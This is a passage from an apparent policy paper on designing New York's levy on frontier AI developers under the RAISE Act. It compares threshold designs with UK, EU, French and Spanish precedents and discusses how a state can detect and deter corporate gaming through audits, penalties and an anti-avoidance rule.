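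The charge counts only some of the revenue of related companies. Section 85 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows the rules to include revenue that another company in the group receives. The consultation proposed to do this for revenue from the provider's own service, such as search engine advertising that a sister company bills for. In one of its examples, a provider must add together the £200 million of revenue from its social media platform and the £150 million from its file-sharing platform. If two sister companies each ran one of the platforms, the proposal seems to leave both below the threshold. They would save £70,000 a year at 0.02%, which would hardly cover the cost of running a second company, so a weak aggregation rule does less damage when the percentage is low.

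The penalties use a wider measure. When a provider and its group are jointly liable for a breach, the maximum penalty depends on the whole group's revenue, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025). For a provider alone, the maximum is £18 million or 10% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is higher. A provider that hid revenue to get below £250 million would save about £50,000 and could face a penalty of up to £25 million.

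The exemption for providers with little British business creates a much larger notch. A provider pays nothing if its revenue from British users is below £10 million, even if it has billions elsewhere. The consultation's reason was that a fee on worldwide revenue might discourage foreign companies from entering the British market. But a company with £10 billion of worldwide revenue and £9.9 million from British users would owe £2 million, or 20% of its British revenue, if it gained another £100,000 in Britain. The dominated range runs from £10 million to £14 million. The number of providers in this position is unclear, because the regulator estimated only that British revenue is typically less than 10% of the worldwide total. The exemption would work better if the fee rose gradually from zero above £10 million.

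### Counting users in the European Union

The European Union charges a supervisory fee under its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal and harmful content online. The fee applies to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission divides its supervision costs among them mainly by number of users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income (profit) in the preceding year. A company with €1 billion of profit therefore pays at most €500,000, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.

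A cap based on profit would work badly for an AI levy. A laboratory that spends more than it earns would owe nothing, and its profitable competitors would have to cover its share. A cap set as a percentage of revenue, like the British government's 0.1%, would protect small developers without exempting large ones that lose money.

User numbers are also harder to verify than audited revenue. In early 2024, the messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million users in the EU, 9% below the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission looked into whether the figure was accurate. The case shows how much can depend on a figure that the company calculates itself, but it is not evidence of avoidance, because the figure may have been accurate. A brief dip below the threshold doesn't help a platform that the DSA already covers, because the platform must stay below it for a full year before losing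 its special status.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the 2023 fees for Meta and TikTok, on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies, but the law required it to use a general legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected this, so anyone copying the scheme should check which rules replaced the old ones. New York could avoid the same problem by publishing a formal rule on how it measures revenue before it sends any bills.

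### When a levy has two tests

A developer can escape New York's levy by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. Suppose staying below the compute threshold costs it a, staying below the revenue threshold costs b, and the levy and duties together cost s. The developer gains from avoidance whenever the smaller of a and b is less than s. If a law charged developers that reached either threshold, a developer would have to stay below both to avoid the levy, and would gain only when a + b was less than s.

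Suppose a developer with $510 million of revenue is planning its first training run above the compute threshold, with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The last tenth of the run would cost $7 million and produce an improvement the developer values at $8 million, so trimming it would lose the developer $1 million. Cutting revenue to $500 million, the revenue threshold, would lose it $5 million of profit. The levy and duties come to $3.5 million a year. If they apply only to developers above both thresholds, the developer trims the run and comes out $2.5 million ahead in the first year. If exceeding either threshold is enough, it would have to trim the run and cut its revenue, losing $6 million to save $3.5 million, so it pays the levy and accepts the duties.

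Recent American proposals have mostly required both a minimum amount of computation and a minimum training cost. An earlier RAISE bill, posted on the New York State Senate website, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also counted smaller models trained on the output of such a model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal safety rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

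ARI wants to limit its rules to a handful of well-resourced developers, and the double test does that. But the spending test resets every year, so a developer that has trained one frontier model and plans $180 million of further training could stay below the threshold by spending $90 million in each of two years.

Casper and colleagues argue that crossing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold should trigger regulation, because a developer can trade money for compute. It can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot of money but uses no compute, or generate the data with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. With both thresholds in place, a developer that makes this trade to stay under one moves closer to the other. A second threshold also helps when one figure is unreliable. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute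 they took, but it knows from the invoice what they cost.

The drawback is that a law with two separate triggers covers more companies. The table shows who would pay under New York's thresholds if the revenue test counted only AI revenue. Without that limit, the "either" version would charge every supermarket and oil company with more than $500 million in sales.

| Company | Operations for its largest model | AI revenue | Must pass both | Either is enough |
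|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Pays | Pays |
| New laboratory with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Owes nothing | Pays |
| Seller of small specialised models | 10^24 | $900 million | Owes nothing | Pays |
| University spin-out | 10^24 | $5 million | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

A flat $2 million levy would take 10% of the new laboratory's revenue, which is a strong argument against combining an "either" test with a flat charge. Suppose instead that each company with a frontier model took the larger of its revenue and its AI research spending, and paid 0.047% of the part above $500 million. If the new laboratory spent $100 million on research, it would owe nothing. If it spent $3 billion, it would owe about $1.2 million. To reduce its bill, a developer would have to reduce whichever figure was larger, and it could escape entirely only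 by keeping both below $500 million. The schedule would have no notch at $500 million for either figure. The state would need to define AI research spending, which would cause some of the same arguments as defining AI revenue.

The compute threshold would still create a notch, and a proportional charge makes that notch worse for large companies. A company with $20 billion of revenue that trains its first model above 10^26 operations would owe $2 million a year under the flat charge, but about $9.2 million a year at 0.047% of its revenue above $500 million. As with the British £10 million exemption, a charge that is small relative to a company's total revenue can still be large relative to what is at stake in the decision that triggers it.

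The state could apply a taper to compute as well. A company whose largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations would pay 10% of its normal charge, one at 1.5 × 10^26 would pay half, and one at 2 × 10^26 or above would pay in full. The $20 billion company would then owe about $0.9 million a year for the smallest of these models, so it would save much less by stopping just below the threshold. The taper would also reduce the amount at stake in disputes about how to count compute. An 8% difference between two estimates would change the charge by at most about $1.5 million, whereas under a single threshold it could determine whether the company owed the whole $9.2 million or nothing.

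### Moving the levy away from other duties

New York's levy and its costly safety duties both begin at $500 million in revenue. The table shows the dominated ranges that would result if the legislature started the flat levy at $600 million in revenue instead and left the duties unchanged, under the two earlier assumptions about what the duties cost.

| Design | Duties cost $1.5 million | Duties cost $10 million |
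|---|---|---|
| Flat levy and duties at $500 million | $7 million | $24 million |
| Duties at $500 million, flat levy at $600 million | $3 million and $4 million | $20 million and $4 million |
| Duties at $500 million, taper from $500 million to $600 million | $3.1 million | $20.8 million |
| Duties at $500 million, 0.047% of revenue above $500 million | $3 million | $20 million |

Separating the thresholds leaves the ranges just as wide in total, but reduces the most that a developer can save at any one threshold. With duties of $1.5 million, the maximum saving falls from $3.5 million to $2 million, so a developer would no longer pay $2.5 million a year for an arrangement that got it below only one threshold. But entity splitting could take a developer's reported revenue from $650 million to below $500 million, which would save it the full $3.5 million even with separate thresholds.

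Raising a flat levy's threshold also leaves fewer companies to pay it. In the example of five developers, only the two largest have more than $600 million of revenue. If they split a $10 million budget equally, each would owe $5 million, and the dominated range above $600 million would be $10 million wide. Raising the threshold would therefore make the levy's notch larger. A taper or a percentage charge on revenue above $500 million avoids this without raising the threshold.

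The Act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, so the Department of Financial Services could try to make that change without a new law by basing them on revenue above $500 million. A developer that had just crossed the threshold would then owe a small share rather than none, which fits the requirement that every large frontier developer pay one.

If the duties cost around $10 million a year, though, the choice of levy schedule makes little difference at the revenue threshold, because the range is at least $20 million wide under every design in the table. Safety duties can't rise by a few cents per dollar as a levy can, but legislators could start different duties at different revenues. Four sets of duties costing $2.5 million each would then create four ranges of $5 million. The legislature would have to decide which duties a developer with $500 million of revenue could safely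 be exempt from, and revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are.

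## Checking for gaming when only a few firms pay

Whichever schedule a state chooses, it has to check the figures that determine who pays. When a tax has thousands of payers, researchers can look for gaming by counting how many fall just below a threshold. A levy on frontier AI developers has too few payers for that, so the state has to examine each developer individually.

### Why a cluster below the threshold proves little

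Suppose twelve developers have each trained a largest model with somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Their runs are spread evenly on a log scale, so a run is as likely to fall in the first tenfold range as in the second, and nobody is avoiding anything. The chance that a given run falls between 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^26 is

p = log₁₀(1.0/0.8) / 2 ≈ 0.048

which gives an average of about 0.58 developers in that band. By chance alone, two or more of the twelve will be there about 11% of the time, and three or more about 2% of the time.

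Now suppose every developer that would have used between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations trims its run to just below 10^26 to avoid the levy.

| Developers between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^26 | Chance if nobody trims | Chance if everyone up to 1.2 × 10^26 trims |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 11% | 29% |
| Three or more | 2% | 8% |

An investigator who waited for a cluster of three would miss universal avoidance 92% of the time. On average, fewer than 0.5 developers would have had a run in the range worth trimming, so there is hardly anything to detect. The investigator would need well over 200 developers to detect the avoidance 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Watching the same twelve developers for several years adds less evidence than it seems to, because a developer's largest model may stay the same from one year to the next.

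A cluster of two is still weak evidence. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that everyone trims and that nobody does, finding two or more developers in the band would raise their estimate of the chance of trimming to about 72%. That is enough to justify asking the developers questions but not billing them, and it doesn't show which of them trimmed its run.

Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' compute. If a published estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would appear in the band only about 21% of the time. If estimates were usually within 30%, the margin that the European Commission allows providers, the developer would appear there about half the time. These errors make a real cluster harder to see but don't make a chance cluster any rarer, because they move about as many runs into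 the band as out of it. A regulator could avoid most of the error by collecting the figures from developers, but it would then be relying on the same figures it wants to check.

### Reported and real size in France

The bunching of French firms at 49 employees, described earlier, appears in the headcounts that employers report on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated those headcounts from payroll records, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Employers must list every employee in these records for social security.

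A longer working paper, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compares the two figures for firms with 30 to 70 employees between 2002 and 2015. The share of firms that reported too few employees on their tax return rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees on the payroll were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on. Some firms reported 49 even when they were more than 20 employees over the threshold.

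Errors in the payroll data would not produce this pattern. If such errors had hidden a real peak at 49, firms with 48 employees on the payroll would also have been unusually likely to report 49, but they were not.

Employers could do this safely because the headcount on the tax return usually has no effect on the tax, so inspectors ignore it. Labour law instead uses a measure based on full-time equivalents, which is hard to calculate and which nobody publishes, so unions and employees rely on the public headcount. The share of firms with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the public headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the true full-time equivalent did.

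Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast afterwards as similar firms that did not. The two groups already differed in size and performance, so this does not prove that the threshold never held any firm back. But earlier estimates of the threshold's cost to the French economy are based on the assumption that firms obey the law, so they may be too high if many firms only pretended to stay small.

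A levy should be based on a figure that the developer also has to report accurately for another purpose, such as revenue in audited accounts. A mismatch between two records doesn't prove cheating, though. Only 10% to 20% of the French firms reported exactly the headcount in the payroll data, and about half reported too few employees even at sizes where underreporting gained them nothing.

### Spain's threshold for closer monitoring

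In Spain, firms stayed below a threshold to avoid closer tax checks. Since 1995, a special unit of the tax authority has monitored firms with more than €6 million of revenue. Tax rates and reporting requirements are the same on both sides of the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) analysed 285,570 sets of annual figures from 1995 to 2007 and found clear bunching of firms' reported revenue below €6 million. Firms in the affected range reported an average of €94,000 less revenue than they otherwise would have, or about 1.6%. That average includes firms that didn't respond to the threshold. Those that did respond cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

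To find out whether these firms had sold less or hidden sales, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at spending on materials and wages as shares of reported revenue. A firm that cuts production to stay below the threshold is more efficient than firms that would be that size anyway, so it spends less on both for each euro of sales. A firm that hides sales still buys the same materials and pays the same wages, so both shares look too high. It may also overstate its purchases to reclaim more VAT and understate its wages to pay less payroll tax.

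| What firms just below the threshold do | Materials share above the threshold | Wage share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide sales | Lower | Lower |
| Hide sales, overstate purchases, understate wages | Lower | Higher |
| **What the data show** | **Lower: 78%, down from almost 80%** | **Higher: 11%, up from 10%** |

The data fit the third pattern. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that these ratios don't establish cause and effect, but the ratios do rule out that firms had only cut production. Some firms may also have split. The online appendix (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2017) explains that the threshold applied to each legal entity or consolidated tax group, not to all companies under the same owner combined.

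The response was about twice as large among firms that sold mainly to other businesses. In metal manufacturing and similar industries, the average cut in reported revenue was €110,000 to €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. A business customer records what it buys, so an auditor can compare its records with the seller's. Extra auditors are therefore more of a threat to firms with business customers, and those firms have more reason to avoid them. Companies that buy from AI developers keep the same kind of records.

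New York could create a similar notch if it audited only developers that reported more than $500 million of revenue. The audits would also miss any developer that wrongly placed itself below the threshold. The state could instead require a one-page return from every frontier developer with more than, say, $300 million of revenue, and from any company that had trained a model with more than 5 × 10^25 operations. The form would cost very little to complete, so companies would have hardly any reason to stay below these lower thresholds. The RAISE Act doesn't currently cover the second group, so including it would require new legislation.

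### Examining one developer

Suppose Fir, an invented developer, reports revenue of $495 million for 2027 and a largest training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are just below New York's thresholds, and either one would exempt it. An examiner should start with records that Fir made for other purposes.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show | What could clear Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
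| Audited accounts | Revenue that an outside auditor has checked | Sales by companies outside the accounts, or calendar-year revenue if the accounts end in June | Monthly sales that add up to the reported total |
| Cloud invoices | How many chips Fir rented, and for how long | How efficiently the chips ran, or which model they trained | Logs from the training run |
| Chip purchases | The most computing Fir could have done in its own data centres | Whether the chips trained models, served customers or sat idle | A record of the jobs each cluster ran |
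| Technical reports | The size of the model and its training data | Any stage of training that the report leaves out | An itemised count that includes those stages |
| Statements to investors | The revenue and plans that Fir described to people it wanted to impress | Revenue for the year, if Fir quoted a run rate | The monthly figures behind the run rate |

Suppose Fir's accounts for the year to June 2028 show revenue of $540 million, $45 million more than it reported to the state. The accounts and the report cover periods that overlap by only six months, so growth of 19% a year would produce the same difference. Monthly sales figures would show whether growth explains the gap or Fir underreported its revenue.

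The invoices could be harder to interpret. If Fir rented 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 120 days, it used 1.24 × 10^26 operations if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. At 31%, it used 9.6 × 10^25, the total it reported. The invoices are consistent with both totals, so the examiner needs the training logs.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could help with such checks. These companies already collect billing and technical data that would show a customer's compute use, and they could probably distinguish training from other work. They can't verify finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data.

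Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping rules to developers that run their own data centres, so that a company could not escape them by calling its computing internal. But the evidence would then come from the company being examined. Chip purchases provide an outside check, because the seller also has a record of them.

Comparisons would be quicker if each developer had to keep an itemised compute report that justifies every estimate and exclusion, as Casper and colleagues propose. The developer should write it during the project, before it knows which exclusions it will need.

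Statements to investors are useful because Fir wants its revenue to look high to investors and low to the state. If it told investors that it earned $560 million in 2027, that figure needs to be reconciled with the one it reported to the state. Fir may have included the full price that resellers charged in the figure it gave investors, or it may have misled either investors or the state.

The next step is to trace ownership, since a sister company's revenue could put Fir over the threshold. The RAISE Act's disclosure statement is only a starting point. Its 5% rule for listing owners applies to privately held developers, but according to the New York State Senate's text, a developer that is publicly traded or has a publicly traded parent has to list only owners with at least 50%, so an owner with 49% would not appear. The Act also doesn't require developers to list sister companies or people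 with the right to appoint directors. An examiner would need the share register, shareholder agreements and major contracts to apply the control tests discussed earlier. Fir could clear itself by showing that somebody else chooses its board.

The examiner should ask for the business reason behind a split or a delay only if the counting rules don't settle the matter. The best evidence is a document written before the developer had any reason to think about the levy. If Fir moved its consumer business into a new company, its explanation is more credible if that company has its own managers and pays market prices for Fir's model. If Fir paused a training run, the examiner can check the logs for signs that the run had become unstable or that another project took over the chips. A missing memo should not count heavily against a small company, where people settle many things in conversation.

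Comparing what a firm lost with what it saved is sometimes enough to judge whether it was gaming the levy. If the pause cost Fir $10 million in lost sales and saved it $3.5 million in levy and duties, Fir almost certainly paused for another reason.

The examiner should then send Fir a draft decision with the figures and documents behind it, and consider Fir's reply before deciding. Other developers may offer evidence too. It could be useful, but they have a financial interest in the result, because in New York each extra payer reduces everyone else's share.

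Fir should be able to appeal to someone who was not involved in the decision. The RAISE Act requires notice and a hearing before the office imposes a penalty, but it sets out no way to appeal the bill a developer receives. The developer would have to use New York's general procedures for challenging an agency's decision. A levy law could require the developer to pay first and receive a refund with interest if it wins, so that nobody appeals just to delay payment.

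A full examination could easily cost the state $100,000 in staff time (an assumed figure). That is reasonable when $2 million depends on the result. If the charge applies only to revenue above $500 million, a developer just over the threshold might owe less than $1,000, so the state should usually accept its audited revenue figure.

### Comparing penalties with the gain

Suppose Fir's true revenue is $530 million, its model is above the compute threshold, and it deliberately reports $495 million. It saves a $2 million levy and $1.5 million of duties. If the state finds out, Fir has to pay the levy and a penalty P, but it keeps the $1.5 million, because it can't carry out last year's safety duties retrospectively. With a probability q of being caught, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

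3.5 × (1 − q) + (1.5 − P) × q

which falls to zero when q = 3.5/(2 + P). The table applies this to the sanctions in the RAISE Act, assuming that Fir goes undetected for a year.

| Sanctions imposed | Penalty on top of the levy | Chance of detection needed to deter Fir |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day for failing to file | $0.37 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| The same, plus a second sum equal to the levy | $2.37 million | 80% |
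| The same, plus $1 million for publishing no safety framework | $3.37 million | 65% |
| The same, plus $3 million for each of four missing quarterly summaries | $15.37 million | 20% |

In the first row, Fir would come out about $1.1 million ahead even if the state always caught it. The second row uses the harsher reading of the Act's ambiguous clause on unpaid assessments. The last two rows use the maximum penalties the attorney general can seek, and are correct only if a court would treat each missing document as a separate violation.

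A legislature could make the deterrent clearer by basing the penalty on what the developer saved. To deter Fir, the penalty would have to be at least $5 million if the state expects to catch half of all false reports, or $12 million if it expects to catch a quarter. A developer that made an honest mistake and had disclosed its method should owe only the levy and interest.

Late payment needs a different rule, because the daily $1,000 does not apply to it. A developer that pays a month late might owe nothing extra or might owe double, depending on how a court reads the same ambiguous clause. Ordinary interest would be fairer. At 10% a year, it would add about $550 a day to a $2 million bill.

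### A general anti-avoidance rule

Penalties for false reports don't affect a developer that reports accurately but has arranged its business to fall below a threshold. Some countries, including Britain and Canada, have a general anti-avoidance rule that lets tax authorities disregard certain arrangements made to avoid tax. The RAISE Act has no such rule.

A version for an AI levy could let the department disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to get below a threshold and it did little to change how the business ran. It would cover a developer that sold a subsidiary on 31 December with an agreement to buy it back in February. It would probably also cover the earlier example of a cloud company that paid for a model by charging less for computing.

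The rule should not apply to a developer that turns away $3 million in sales or permanently stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The sales never happened and the larger model doesn't exist, so the department would be charging the developer for something it didn't do. Only a better levy schedule can reduce the incentive to hold back in these ways.

The main objection to such a rule is that developers can't be sure in advance what they will owe. Suppose a developer starts a contract in January because the customer asked it to, and the later date also keeps its annual revenue at $499 million. With a specific timing rule, the developer could look up whether it owes the levy, but with a general rule it has to guess how an official will later interpret its motives. A cautious developer might abandon a sensible reorganisation, while one with better lawyers goes ahead with an artificial one.

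With so few payers, the state can let a developer describe a planned transaction to the department and receive a binding answer within, say, 60 days. This service would be expensive to offer for an ordinary tax. Tax authorities can normally publish such answers without names so that other taxpayers can learn from them, but with only five developers, everyone in the industry would recognise the transaction. The department could instead publish the general principle and leave out the facts.

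A general rule also tempts legislators to draft the rest of the law loosely. The specific rules on affiliates, successors and earlier training runs cover most of the known ways to avoid the levy, and they don't require anyone to prove a motive. If the law includes them, a narrow general rule is worth adding to a flat charge, as long as developers can find out in advance whether it applies to them and owe no penalty for arrangements they disclosed. The legislature should enact the general rule itself, because a court might find that the department had no power to create it. If the charge rises gradually from zero, the general rule would probably protect too little revenue at the threshold to justify the uncertainty.
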